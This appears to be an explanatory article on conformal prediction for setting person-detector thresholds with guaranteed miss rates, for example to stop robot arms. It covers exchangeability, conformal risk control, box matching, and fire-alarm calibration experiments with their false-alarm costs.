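# Conformal guarantees on the miss rate of person detectors, and the exchangeability assumption behind them

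## What does a conformal guarantee say about a person detector?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses the ranks of a trained model's scores on labelled examples to set a cut-off that keeps the probability of an error below a figure the user chooses. A person detector is a learned model that returns boxes around the people in an image, each with a confidence score. Its most dangerous error is a miss, when it returns no box for someone in front of the camera. Conformal prediction can guarantee that, among images that contain a person, the detector misses at most 5% on average, without requiring any knowledge of how the detector works inside. The guarantee depends on an assumption about where the images come from.

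### A camera that has to stop a robot

A robot arm in a factory might lift parts onto a bench with no fence around it. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual safeguard under ISO 10218-1, a safety standard for industrial robots, which is to stop the robot when a human enters a zone fixed in advance. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a colour-and-depth camera that takes 30 images a second at 640 × 480 pixels and covers the floor in front of the cell, including the warning and protective fields. That camera records where people go, to help lay out the zones. If the camera itself had to trigger the stop, safety would depend on whether the detector finds a person who has just walked in.

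*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that most detectors share. The model proposes a large number of boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Non-maximum suppression then removes boxes that duplicate one another, and the system discards any box whose score is below a threshold. The remaining boxes are the output. In the robot cell, one remaining box around a person in the zone is enough to stop the arm.

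Counting errors requires comparing the surviving boxes with the true boxes, which a human annotator has drawn. *LFA* (2026), which covers monitoring detectors in automated driving, uses a common rule. It pairs each predicted box with the true box of the same class that it overlaps most, if the overlap is at least 0.5. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. (A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to one side scores exactly 0.5.) An unmatched true box is a miss, also called a false negative. A false alarm is a kept box where there is no person, which stops the machine unnecessarily. The overlap rule is stricter than a robot cell needs, since a badly placed box would still stop the arm.

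Engineers choose the detector's threshold after training. Raising it removes false alarms but adds misses, and lowering it does the reverse. According to *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025), the aim from a safety perspective is an operating point at which the detector misses no safety-critical pedestrian. This may be impossible at any threshold. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) examined the fire and smoke images that a small detector scored lowest and found that it had produced no boxes for them even at a threshold of 0.001, so lowering the threshold further would not have helped.

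The same work shows why a round number such as 0.5 is a poor choice of threshold. Sandireddy ran two public detectors over the same test images. At a threshold of 0.5, one missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. To bring the misses down to 5%, the first needed a threshold of about 0.28 and the second about 0.42. The same point applies to person detectors, because a confidence score is not a probability and 0.5 from one detector does not mean the same as 0.5 from another.

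A modern detector with a conventional threshold can miss many people. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested a large version of YOLOv8, a widely used detector, on 2,693 images from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. With the threshold at 0.5, it found 64.3% of the people in them, so it missed more than a third. That figure should not be applied to a robot cell. Earlier analyses cited in the paper name small size and partial concealment as the main causes of detector failures, and small size should be less of a problem for a camera mounted a few metres from the floor it watches.

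Misses are awkward because they leave no trace at the time. After a false alarm, the robot stands still and a worker can see that nobody is there. After a miss, the controller receives an empty list of boxes, as it would from an empty floor, and the arm keeps moving. Zimmermann and colleagues call these silent failures. Some researchers train a second model to predict from the detector's internal activity whether it has just missed something. *TRIM* (2026), a monitor of this kind for detectors that work on 3D scans, learns from labelled recordings but has to run without labels in service, where there are no true boxes to compare with. A miss rate can therefore be measured only on images that people have labelled, and the question is what that measurement proves about the next, unlabelled image.

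### Exchangeable examples

The proof of a conformal guarantee assumes that the labelled images and the next image are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in every order. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines examples Z₁, …, Zₙ as exchangeable if (Z₁, …, Zₙ) and (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n)) have the same distribution for every permutation σ of the indices 1 to n.

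If ten cards numbered 1 to 10 are shuffled and three are dealt, the sequence 2, 7, 9 is exactly as probable as 9, 2, 7 or any other order of the same cards, so the three cards are exchangeable. Days are not exchangeable in a place where dry (D) and rainy (R) weather comes in spells. The six-day records DDDRRR and DRDRDR each contain three dry and three rainy days, but the first is much more probable. A slow trend also breaks exchangeability. Noon temperatures tend to rise from January to July, so a list of them is much more probable in its original order than in reverse.

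Statistics textbooks more often assume that data are "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d., which means that every example comes from the same distribution and knowing some of them doesn't help you predict the others. I.i.d. examples are always exchangeable, but the reverse isn't always true. Each of the three cards is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, so they are identically distributed, but they aren't independent, because if the first is a 10 the second cannot be. Or suppose an engineer tosses a coin to choose one of two cameras and then draws all the images at random from the chosen one. The images are exchangeable but not independent, because you can tell from the first few which camera was chosen.

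*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to tune warning systems for robots. It describes exchangeability as a strong assumption, though weaker than i.i.d., and points out that the method needs only a limited form of it. Each new example, taken individually, must be exchangeable with the calibration examples, but the new examples can depend on each other in any way. In the paper's driving case, each calibration example is a short snippet from a different randomly chosen scene, while a car in use meets many snippets of one scene. The guarantee still holds for each snippet because any one of them could have been a calibration snippet. But failures can cluster, because a warning that fails on one snippet may be more likely to fail on the next.

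### The rank argument

Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version of the method, sets the threshold on data kept separate from the training data. Its simplest use for a person detector treats each image as a single yes-or-no decision. Each image gets one alarm score, which is the highest confidence of any person box in it, or 0 if there is no box. The robot stops if the alarm score is at or above the threshold t. A miss here is an image that contains a person but has an alarm score below t. If two people are present and the detector finds one, the image does not count as missed. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to averages such as the fraction of people missed.

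Sandireddy's derivation for fire alarms carries over word for word:

1. Collect n images that contain a person and that played no part in training. This is the calibration set. Images of an empty floor are of no use for this purpose.
2. Run the detector on them and sort the n alarm scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the miss budget α, the largest miss rate you will accept, and compute k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
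4. Set the threshold t to the k-th lowest score. If k is 0, stop the robot on every image.

Suppose a new image contains a person, and that its alarm score and the n calibration scores are all different. The detector is fixed, so if the images are exchangeable, their scores are too, and all (n + 1)! orderings of the scores are equally likely. The new score takes each of the n + 1 ranks in n! of these orderings, so each rank has probability n!/(n + 1)! = 1/(n + 1). A miss occurs when the new score is below the k-th lowest calibration score, which happens exactly when its rank, counted from the lowest, is between 1 and k. The probability of a miss is therefore k/(n + 1), which is at most α because k was rounded down from α(n + 1). This upper bound still holds if some scores are equal, because a score equal to the threshold still stops the robot.

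With n = 99 and α = 0.05, k = ⌊0.05 × 100⌋ = 5. Suppose the five lowest of the 99 alarm scores are 0.08, 0.13, 0.21, 0.26 and 0.31. The threshold is then 0.31. The new image's score is equally likely to rank in any of 100 positions, and the detector misses the image if its score ranks in the lowest five. The probability of a miss is therefore 5/100, which equals α.

The "+ 1" keeps the probability of a miss within the budget. Suppose the budget is 5%, n = 100, and an engineer sets the threshold so that exactly 5 of the 100 calibration images fall below it. The threshold is then the sixth-lowest score, and the probability of missing a new image is 6/101, or 5.9%. The conformal rule gives k = ⌊5.05⌋ = 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score and the probability is 5/101, just under 5%. The formula also sets a minimum amount of data. With a 5% budget and 18 images, k is 0 and the only safe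 rule is to always stop, but with 19 images the threshold can be the lowest score seen. In general, the rule needs at least 1/α − 1 images with people in them, which is 999 for a budget of one in a thousand.

The calibration images must also be new to the detector, because a detector tends to give higher scores to images it was trained on. If those images were used for calibration, a new image would tend to rank low, and the ranks would no longer be equally likely.

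Some conformal methods for detectors only adjust the size of boxes, so that a box that has already found a person covers the whole person with a given probability. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) distinguishes these guarantees, which ignore missed objects, from those that account for them. A guarantee accounts for misses if the method calibrates the detector's threshold with a loss that counts them, or if it enlarges the boxes until they cover every true object. Enlarging boxes fails on an image where the detector returned none. A buyer who reads "95% conformal coverage" on a data sheet should ask whether the guarantee accounts for missed people.

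### What "distribution-free" means

The rank argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution of images or scores, or on the design of the detector, so people who work on conformal prediction call the guarantee distribution-free. Angelopoulos and colleagues add that it is finite-sample, meaning that it holds at n = 99 or any other n, not only in the limit of infinite data. Such guarantees are rare for neural networks with millions of parameters.

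The guarantee holds for any distribution of images, even an unknown one, but the new image must come from the same distribution as the calibration images. If an engineer calibrates the detector on summer daylight images and then uses it on December nights, the theorem gives no guarantee about the miss rate, however carefully the engineer computed the threshold.

The bound covers only misses, so even a weak detector can satisfy it by raising many false alarms. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, stress that the guarantee always holds but its usefulness depends on the scores. If a detector returned random numbers, calibration with a 5% miss budget would put the threshold near the bottom of their range. The robot would then stay within the budget by stopping on about 95% of all images, whether or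 not anyone was there. A real detector can also fail this way. If it returns no box on five of the 99 calibration images, the threshold, which is the fifth-lowest score, is 0. Every image reaches that threshold, so the robot never moves. Luo and colleagues likewise note that a warning system that always raises the alarm satisfies any limit on misses.

The probability of a miss is taken over the random draw of both the calibration images and the new image. It is therefore an average over all the calibration sets one might have collected, and the threshold from one particular set can give a somewhat lower or higher miss rate.

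The exchangeability assumption may not hold in a factory. When a camera takes 30 images a second, consecutive images are very similar, so their order matters. Lighting, clothing and the layout of the floor also change over the months. Thumm and colleagues, who built a conformal safety system for a robot workspace, write that exchangeability is "unlikely to hold in unseen situations", and they added a separate monitor to detect inputs from such situations.

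The per-image miss rate may also be the wrong quantity to bound. Allowing a 5% miss rate is harmless if the detector finds a missed person in the next image, a thirtieth of a second later, but the guarantee is useless if the detector misses the same person from the moment they walk in until they leave. Machinery safety standards instead limit dangerous failures per hour. For collaborative robots, Thumm and colleagues give the common target as fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

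## How is a detector's threshold set so that few people are missed?

The rank rule counts an image as found if any box in it reaches the threshold. That suits a robot arm that stops for anyone, but not a warehouse truck that steers around people, because the truck can avoid only the people whose boxes it receives. If three people stand in its path and the detector returns a box for only one, the truck's engineers would want to record two-thirds of a miss, not zero. Conformal risk control (CRC), an extension of conformal prediction by Angelopoulos and colleagues, can handle such fractions because it bounds the expected value of a loss, a number that measures the detector's error on one image.

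### The loss of one image

Suppose an image shows two people, and the boxes around them score 0.80 and 0.35. Let the loss L(t) be the fraction of people missed at threshold t. If t is above 0.80, the detector misses both people and L(t) = 1. If t is above 0.35 but no higher than 0.80, L(t) = 1/2. If t is 0.35 or lower, L(t) = 0. Each calibration image has its own step function like this one, and lowering the threshold never increases the loss.

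Besides exchangeable images, CRC has three conditions on the loss:

- No image's loss can exceed a fixed number B. For a fraction, B = 1.
- Lowering the threshold never raises the loss of any image.
- At the lowest threshold, the loss of every image is at most the miss budget α.

The fraction of people missed satisfies the first two conditions. The last is harder to satisfy because it must hold for every image rather than on average, and the detector draws no box around some people at any threshold.

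### The rule for the threshold

The engineer labels n images, runs the detector on them and chooses the highest threshold t for which

(L₁(t) + L₂(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Nobody has labelled the new image, so its loss is unknown, and the rule puts the worst possible value, B, in its place. (Angelopoulos and colleagues write the rule for a parameter λ that rises as the output becomes more cautious. For a detector, λ = 1 − t.)

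With 999 calibration images, a budget of 1% and B = 1, the losses plus 1 may total at most 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the losses may total at most 9. The detector reaches this limit if it misses the only person in each of nine images. It also reaches it by missing the only person in each of four images, one of two people in each of six others, and one of three people in each of another six, since 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. If every loss is 0 or 1, the rule gives the same threshold as ranking. Ranking uses k = 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest alarm score and nine images fall below it.

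The detector has to process each image only once. A loss can change only when the threshold passes a box's score, so the engineer can sort all the scores and lower the threshold from above the highest one until the losses sum to 9 or less.

Assuming the worst about the new image barely lowers the allowed calibration miss rate once the calibration set is large. With 99 images and the same 1% limit, the detector must not miss anyone in the calibration set. With 999 images the calibration miss rate can be 9/999, or 0.90%, and with 9,999 images it can be 0.99%.

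### Why the bound holds

The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues compares this threshold with t*, the highest threshold at which the losses on all 1,000 images, including the new one, sum to at most 10. Nobody could compute t* in practice, because that would require the new image's label.

1. The CRC threshold is never higher than t*. At the CRC threshold, the 999 calibration losses sum to at most 9 and the new image adds at most 1, so the total is at most 10. By definition, t* is the highest threshold with that property.
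2. Lowering the threshold never raises a loss. The new image's loss at the CRC threshold is therefore no greater than its loss at t*.
3. The value of t* depends on which 1,000 images there are, but not on their order. Because the images are exchangeable, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the new one. The expected loss of the new image at t* is therefore the average of all 1,000 losses, which is at most 10/1,000, or 1%.

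By steps 2 and 3, the expected loss at the CRC threshold is at most 1%. The condition on the lowest threshold ensures that t* exists, because it keeps the average of the 1,000 losses at that threshold within the budget.

An upper bound alone would allow a wasteful rule that always set the threshold near zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), which is 0.8% in the example. This lower bound also requires that the images are i.i.d., that the losses are not negative, and that the loss has zero probability of jumping at any particular threshold. A detector that rounds its scores to two decimals would violate the last condition, because many images would have a jump at exactly 0.35. For losses that are always 0 or 1, an earlier result gives a slightly better bound of α − 1/(n + 1), or 0.9%. The lower bound limits how far the miss rate can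 fall below the budget, but it does not limit false alarms.

Step 2 fails if the loss can rise as the threshold falls. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then be arbitrarily close to B, whatever the budget. They fix this by replacing the loss at each threshold with the largest value it takes at that threshold or any lower one. The replacement never rises as the threshold falls and is never smaller than the original loss, so a bound on it also bounds the original.

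The remedy works well only when the original loss is nearly monotone, meaning that it hardly ever rises. The share of kept boxes that are false alarms is far from monotone. At thresholds near zero, most kept boxes are false alarms, so the largest share at or below any threshold is close to 1 and no threshold satisfies the rule. Andéol and colleagues report that this approach generally fails for false alarms, and their guarantees cover only missed or badly covered objects. They point to another framework, Learn Then Test, which chooses settings through multiple testing. Other researchers have used it to control false alarms and misses together when counting ovarian follicles in medical images.

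### Matching boxes to people

One example in the CRC paper bounds the fraction of a gut polyp's pixels that an image model fails to mark. Every pixel has its own score, so it is clear which output belongs to which part of the polyp. A detector returns boxes, so the engineer must decide which person, if any, each box belongs to before counting misses.

A predicted box is close enough to a person if their overlap reaches a set minimum, such as 0.5. A second rule is needed for boxes that are close enough to two people. In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) take the true boxes one at a time and assign each the most confident unassigned predicted box with enough overlap. Other methods let one predicted box match several objects. If two people of equal size stand side by side and one box fits exactly around both, it overlaps each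 of them by 0.5. With a minimum of 0.5, the detector has found both people if a box can be matched twice, but has missed one if it can't. A figure such as "1% of people missed" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the matching rule.

In the railway procedure, lowering the threshold never increases the number of misses. It only adds boxes with lower scores, and the procedure tests those last, so anyone who already has a box keeps it.

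It also matters whether each example is a person or an image. Andéol and colleagues, in their 2025 work on sequential risk control, treat an image and everyone in it as a single example. Treating each person as a separate example would implicitly assume that people in the same image are independent, but two workers at the same bench stand in the same light, and the same pallet may hide them both.

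### Which loss to bound

Suppose a calibration image shows three workers, A, B and C. The detector returns five boxes: worker A (0.90), a coat on a hook (0.70), worker B (0.55), a reflection in a window (0.40) and worker C (0.15). Four possible losses score this image differently.

| Threshold | Boxes kept | Fraction of people missed | Any person missed | Box-count-recall | Box-count-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
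| 0.80 | A | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 0.60 | A, coat | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0.50 | A, coat, B | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | A, coat, B, reflection | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | all five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "any person missed" loss is 1 if at least one person has no matching box and 0 otherwise. It is never smaller than the fraction of people missed, so it leads to the same threshold or a lower one. The difference is large in crowded images. With a budget of 1%, the fraction loss allows the detector to miss one person out of ten in 10% of all images, while the "any person missed" loss allows misses in at most 1% of images on average.

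The two box-count losses come from Andéol and colleagues. Box-count-threshold is 1 if the detector keeps fewer boxes than there are people, and 0 otherwise. Box-count-recall is the shortfall divided by the number of people. Neither loss depends on where the boxes are. At a threshold of 0.50, the detector keeps three boxes for three people, so both losses are zero, although one box is around a coat and none is around worker C.

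If each person needs a separate box, the detector must keep at least as many boxes as it finds people, so box-count-recall can never exceed the fraction of people missed. An upper bound on that fraction is therefore also an upper bound on box-count-recall, but the reverse does not hold.

Andéol and colleagues defend the simpler losses because a good detector's most confident boxes usually lie close to real objects. With their models and images, they found no need to take location into account at this stage, but they warn that this may not be true in general. A factory camera is a likely exception, because it is pointed at the same scene all day and the detector could repeatedly mistake the same coat hook for a person.

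The same work describes losses that do depend on location, but the researchers generally did not test them. One is 0 for a person if some kept box contains the person's entire true box, and 1 otherwise. This strict loss quickly drives the threshold down, so they advise using it only after enlarging every box by a margin fixed in advance. Another is 0 if some kept box lies within a set distance of the true box. If the distance is 1 minus the overlap, this very nearly matches the usual definition of a miss. An engineer can average such losses over the people in an image, which gives the fraction missed, or take the largest, which gives the "any person missed" loss. Ordinary CRC applies to either.

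The alarm score of the rank rule also ignores location, so a box around a coat stops the robot just as a box around a worker does. If the robot only stops, the worker is equally safe either way. But if someone takes the coat away, images that passed calibration only because of it would become misses, and the guarantee would no longer hold for the old threshold.

### Confidence first, then margins and classes

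For a truck to keep its distance from people, its detector must locate them and distinguish them from other trucks. The detector then has three settings to calibrate: the threshold, a margin to add around each box, and a cut-off that decides which class labels to list for each box. The right margin depends on which boxes the threshold keeps, so an engineer can't calibrate the settings separately. Andéol and colleagues developed Sequential Conformal Risk Control (SeqCRC) for this problem.

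In one of their experiments they used 2,500 calibration images from COCO, with budgets of 2% for the confidence loss, 5% for the margins and 5% for the classes. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Compute two thresholds from the confidence losses. The cautious threshold is the highest at which the losses sum to at most 0.02 × 2,501 − 1 = 49.02. The optimistic threshold leaves out the extra 1, so it is the highest at which they sum to at most 50.02.
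2. Keep the boxes that reach the optimistic threshold and match them to the true boxes. Find the smallest margin at which the location losses sum to at most 0.05 × 2,501 − 1 = 124.05. Find the class cut-off in the same way.
3. On new images, use the cautious threshold together with the margin and class cut-off from step 2.

The location loss can be the fraction of true boxes that do not lie entirely inside their matched, enlarged boxes. A milder version is the average share of a true box's area left uncovered. To check that step 2 will have a solution, step 1 also computes the location loss with the widest possible margin and the class loss with the longest possible list of labels. It then uses the largest of the average confidence, location and class losses.

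The two thresholds allow the proof to use the symmetry argument twice on the same data. As before, the proof uses hypothetical ideal settings computed from all 2,501 images, including the new one. The ideal threshold is the highest at which the 2,501 losses sum to at most 50.02. The new image's loss is between 0 and 1, so the ideal threshold lies between the cautious and optimistic thresholds.

At the optimistic threshold, the detector keeps no more boxes than it would at the ideal threshold. The calibration losses in step 2 are therefore at least as large as under the ideal settings, so the resulting margin is at least as wide. On a new image, the detector uses the cautious threshold and keeps at least as many boxes as it would at the ideal one. Because the margins are also at least as wide, the loss is no greater than under the ideal settings. The ideal settings do not depend on the order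 of the images, and the expected loss under them is at most 5%.

If the engineer also used the cautious threshold in step 2, the extra boxes could make the margin narrower than the ideal one, and the comparison would fail. The engineer could also avoid this problem by calibrating the threshold and the margin on separate images. According to Andéol and colleagues, a similar method for ranking search results needs two separate calibration sets for a finite-sample guarantee, whereas SeqCRC needs only one.

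The larger of two losses is never more than their sum, so the 5% bounds on location and class together limit the expected value of the larger loss to at most 10%. The engineer must choose all the budgets before looking at the calibration data, and the location and class budgets must each exceed the confidence budget by at least B/(n + 1).

The argument requires that keeping more boxes never increases the location or class loss, but matching can violate this requirement. SeqCRC matches each true box to the nearest predicted box, where "nearest" can mean closest in position, in class or in a mixture of the two. For example, one box might cover a whole worker and give "person" a probability of 0.6, while a second box with lower confidence covers only the worker's legs but gives "person" a probability of 0.9. If matching is by class, lowering the threshold enough to keep the second box switches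 the match to it. The matched box then no longer covers the whole worker, so the location loss rises from 0 to 1.

Andéol and colleagues deal with this by replacing the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at any lower threshold, as in the CRC paper. This widens the margins, and would make them much wider if it included thresholds close to zero, where the losses are erratic. They therefore discard all boxes with scores below 0.001 before calibration. They chose that figure without looking at the data, so the guarantee still holds.

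SeqCRC accounts for a missed person by matching them with the nearest kept box. If worker C has no box, the nearest might be the one around the coat, and C counts as uncovered until the margin is wide enough for that box to reach C. The bound on location therefore limits the expected fraction of people who lie outside the enlarged boxes, but the detector may not have recognised everyone inside them.

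### Guarantees that leave out missed people

In their study of railway signals, Andéol, Fel and colleagues calibrated only the boxes around signals that the detector had already found. They collected 1,395 images from videos of 25 French railway lines and set margins so that, when the detector correctly finds a signal, the enlarged box contains the whole signal at least 90% of the time on average. Without margins, the predicted boxes fully contained 10.6% of the detected signals. Adding a fixed number of pixels to each side raised this to 92.1%. Both figures exclude signals that the detector missed, and the researchers write that false negatives "cannot be taken care of by box-wise CP" (conformal prediction).

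If a detector finds 60 out of 100 people and its enlarged boxes fully contain 90% of those 60, the boxes fully contain only 54 of the 100. The 90% guarantee still holds because it applies only to the people the detector found.

A guarantee that covers only detected objects can make a worse detector look better. In *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) compared detectors on 3,414 railway images from 41 videos by their "stretch", the factor by which calibration enlarges the boxes. When they calibrated only on detected signals, a YOLOv5 model further trained on railway images needed a stretch of 1.33, and DETR needed 1.61. YOLOv5 needed less because it returned few boxes, and those were accurate. When they used conformal risk control with a loss that counted every signal not fully covered, whether or not the detector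 had found it, the stretch rose to 13.06 for YOLOv5 and 3.36 for DETR.

Even that second calibration adjusted only the margins. The researchers had already fixed the detector's threshold at 0.3. Without further training on railway images, neither YOLOv5 nor DETR could meet a 10% budget at any margin, because too many images had no box above the threshold to enlarge.

Florence de Grancey and colleagues introduced the approach in 2022 for pedestrians seen from a vehicle. According to the railway papers, their box-by-box method covers only detected pedestrians. They also proposed a whole-image version that counts undetected people. It finds a margin at which the boxes cover at least 75% of the people in an image, with a chosen probability, so in an image of four people, one can always go uncovered without counting as an error.

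In 2024, Alexander Timans and colleagues published a two-step method that gives each object a set of possible classes and a margin suited to the class. Andéol and colleagues note that this method offers no guarantee on the number of objects found. They also describe an earlier method by Shuo Li and colleagues that calibrates the confidence scores as well as the classes and locations. That earlier method depends on the internal stages of the Faster R-CNN family of detectors, so it does not transfer directly to YOLO or DETR.

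### People who get no box

If a detector returns no box for a person at any score, as happened with some of Sandireddy's fire and smoke images, no threshold can recover that person. The miss rate therefore can't be lower than the fraction of such people.

The floor conflicts with CRC's condition on the lowest threshold. If an image shows m people and one of them has no box, its loss is at least 1/m at every threshold. With a budget of 1%, that loss is within the budget only if the image shows at least 100 people. For images with fewer people, the condition therefore requires the detector to return a matching box for every person who could appear, and no test can confirm that. SeqCRC's bound on the confidence loss depends on the same condition, although for a box-count loss it is enough to have as many boxes as people, wherever the boxes are.

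If the condition fails, the proof breaks down for draws where the average loss over the n + 1 images exceeds the budget even at a threshold of zero. Such draws are rare when the floor is well below the budget and the calibration set is large, but usual when the floor is above the budget. With 999 images and a 1% budget, no threshold satisfies the rule if ten of the images each contain a single person for whom the detector has no box, because their losses sum to 10 and the limit is 9.

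Angelopoulos and colleagues' convention is to use the most cautious setting available if none satisfies the rule. For a detector, this is a threshold of zero, which still misses everyone the detector draws no box around. A program that follows this convention returns a threshold even when the rule isn't satisfied, so the engineer has to check that separately.

If the machine can stop, the engineer can add one more setting, below the threshold of zero, at which it stops regardless of what the detector returns. No one is missed at that setting, so every loss is zero and the condition holds for any detector. The upper bound of the theorem then applies in full. If too many people in the calibration set have no box, the rule selects the new setting and the machine never moves. The miss rate is then zero rather than close to 1%. The lower bound does not rule this out, because the losses can all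 drop at the same setting.

The detector produces some of the missing boxes, but later processing deletes them. If one worker stands close behind another, non-maximum suppression can remove the second worker's box as a duplicate. Andéol and colleagues used an overlap limit of 0.5 in their experiments. Discarding all boxes that score below 0.001 also raises the lowest miss rate that any threshold can achieve. An engineer can relax both steps and accept more duplicate boxes, or retrain the detector on the kinds of people it fails to box. Either change alters the boxes or their scores, so the engineer has to calibrate the threshold again on fresh images.

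## How well does it work when conditions stay the same, and what does it cost?

Researchers usually test a calibrated threshold by randomly dividing a single pool of labelled images, setting the threshold on one part and counting the misses on the other. The random division makes the images exchangeable regardless of what they show, so the theorem already bounds the average miss rate. A miss rate far above the chosen limit would point to a programming mistake or an unlucky division. These experiments are most useful for measuring false alarms and surplus boxes, which the theorem does not limit.

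Sandireddy ran such a test on fire and smoke alarms, and Andéol and colleagues ran one on everyday photographs. So did Bao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems*. None of them tested a person detector in a factory or warehouse. The fire alarm is most like a robot's stop signal, because it gives one yes-or-no output per image.

### Fire and smoke alarms

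D-Fire is a public collection of 21,527 images, which its creators divided into 17,221 for training and 4,306 for testing. Using only the test images, Sandireddy evaluated two small public detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, that others had trained on D-Fire. Sandireddy randomly split the test images in half 200 times. Each time, Sandireddy used the images with fire or smoke in one half to set the threshold, then measured the miss rate and the false-alarm rate on the other half. The false-alarm rate is the share of images without fire or smoke that raise the alarm.

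Sandireddy compared three ways of turning an image's boxes into one alarm score:

- The highest score is the confidence of the most confident box, as in the rank rule for the robot arm.
- Noisy-OR lets weak boxes add up. It takes the three most confident boxes, with scores c₁, c₂ and c₃, and computes 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)(1 − c₃). Three boxes at 0.3 give 1 − 0.7³ = 0.66.
- The area rule ignores any box that covers less than 0.1% of the image, on the idea that such boxes are often noise, and takes the highest score among the rest.

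The average miss rate was at or just below the budget in all 18 combinations of two detectors, three scores and three miss budgets. It was 9.8% or 9.9% for a budget of 10%, 4.8% or 4.9% for 5%, and 0.9% or 1.0% for 1%. Miss rates for single divisions of the data varied around these averages with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so some exceeded the budget.

The false-alarm rates varied far more:

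| Detector | Alarm score | False alarms, 10% miss budget | False alarms, 5% miss budget | False alarms, 1% miss budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | Highest score | 1.3% | 2.3% | 9.2% |
| YOLOv8n | Noisy-OR | 1.0% | 1.9% | 8.4% |
| YOLOv8n | Area rule | 1.5% | 3.0% | 19.1% |
| YOLOv5s | Highest score | 0.8% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| YOLOv5s | Noisy-OR | 0.5% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| YOLOv5s | Area rule | 0.8% | 1.9% | 21.9% |

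False alarms rise fastest when the allowed miss rate is already low. With YOLOv8n and the highest score, lowering the allowed miss rate from 10% to 5% added 0.2 percentage points of false alarms for each point it took off the actual miss rate. Lowering it from 5% to 1% added about 1.8 points for each point. A strict limit puts the threshold among the scores of the hardest images, such as a thin plume in haze, and many harmless images score as high as those do. Some of the hardest images had no box, which pushes the threshold down further.

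Calibration only chooses a point on the detector's existing trade-off between misses and false alarms. A fixed threshold of 0.25 happened to suit YOLOv8n, which missed 4.3% of the images with fire or smoke and raised false alarms on 2.4% of the others, close to its results when calibrated to a 5% miss budget. At the same threshold, YOLOv5s missed only 2.3% but raised false alarms on 2.9% of the images without fire or smoke, about twice the 1.4% needed to meet a 5% budget. A user would have needed labelled images to find out how well the fixed threshold suited either detector.

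A fixed threshold can also make the wrong alarm score look better. At 0.25, noisy-OR raised more false alarms than the highest score did (3.2% against 2.4% for YOLOv8n), because combining boxes raises every score, but it raised fewer once both had the same 5% miss budget. The area rule had the fewest false alarms of the three at 0.25, but by far the most with a 1% budget. Some of the hardest images contained only a small, distant fire or a thin plume, and the rule discarded the small boxes that might have found them, so the threshold had to drop almost to zero. In a robot cell, a filter that discards small boxes to reduce nuisance stops could cause more of them in the same way if the camera sometimes sees only a worker's arm or head.

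The average also hid a higher miss rate on images with smoke only. With the highest score and a 5% budget, the two detectors caught 99.6% and 99.2% of the images with both fire and smoke, and 95.4% and 98.1% of those with fire only, but just 91.8% and 91.4% of those with smoke only. Better results on the easier images offset the smoke-only miss rate of more than 8%. Sandireddy points out that faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so the detectors did worst where an early warning would be most useful.

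### From false alarms to stops per hour

YOLOv8n's false-alarm rate of 2.3% at a 5% budget can produce many false alarms at a camera's frame rate. The robot-cell camera described earlier takes 30 images a second, or 108,000 an hour. If the floor were empty for the whole hour and this rate applied, 2,484 images would raise a false alarm.

The number of stops depends on how those images are grouped. If each image were independent of the last, the robot would receive a false alarm about 41 times a minute and would hardly move. Real false alarms come in runs, because whatever caused one is usually still there in the next image. If each run lasts ten seconds, or 300 images, the robot stops 2,484 / 300 ≈ 8 times an hour. The 10% miss budget then gives about 5 stops an hour and the 1% budget about 33. One stop an hour would require a false-alarm rate of 1/360, or 0.28%, which no combination in the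 table reaches, even with a 10% miss budget.

The ten seconds is an assumption made for the calculation, and fire alarms are only a rough guide to person detectors. The harmless images in D-Fire often show things that resemble fire or smoke, such as a forest in fog or a warm wall lamp, so the false-alarm rate in an ordinary scene could well be lower. With a fixed camera, the rate also depends heavily on one unchanging background. If a coat on a hook scores 0.30 and the threshold is 0.28, the robot stops until somebody moves the coat. If nothing in the background scores that high, there may be no false alarms for weeks. An engineer would have to measure the rate in the robot's own cell, which is fairly easy because recordings of an empty floor need almost no labelling.

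Stopping the robot only after several alarms in a row removes brief false alarms, but it also turns some detections into misses, so the guarantee for the threshold calibrated on single images no longer holds. The engineer would have to calibrate the whole stopping rule instead.

### Surplus boxes in everyday photographs

A low threshold keeps many surplus bounding boxes, and a warehouse truck that steers around people has to avoid each one as an obstacle.

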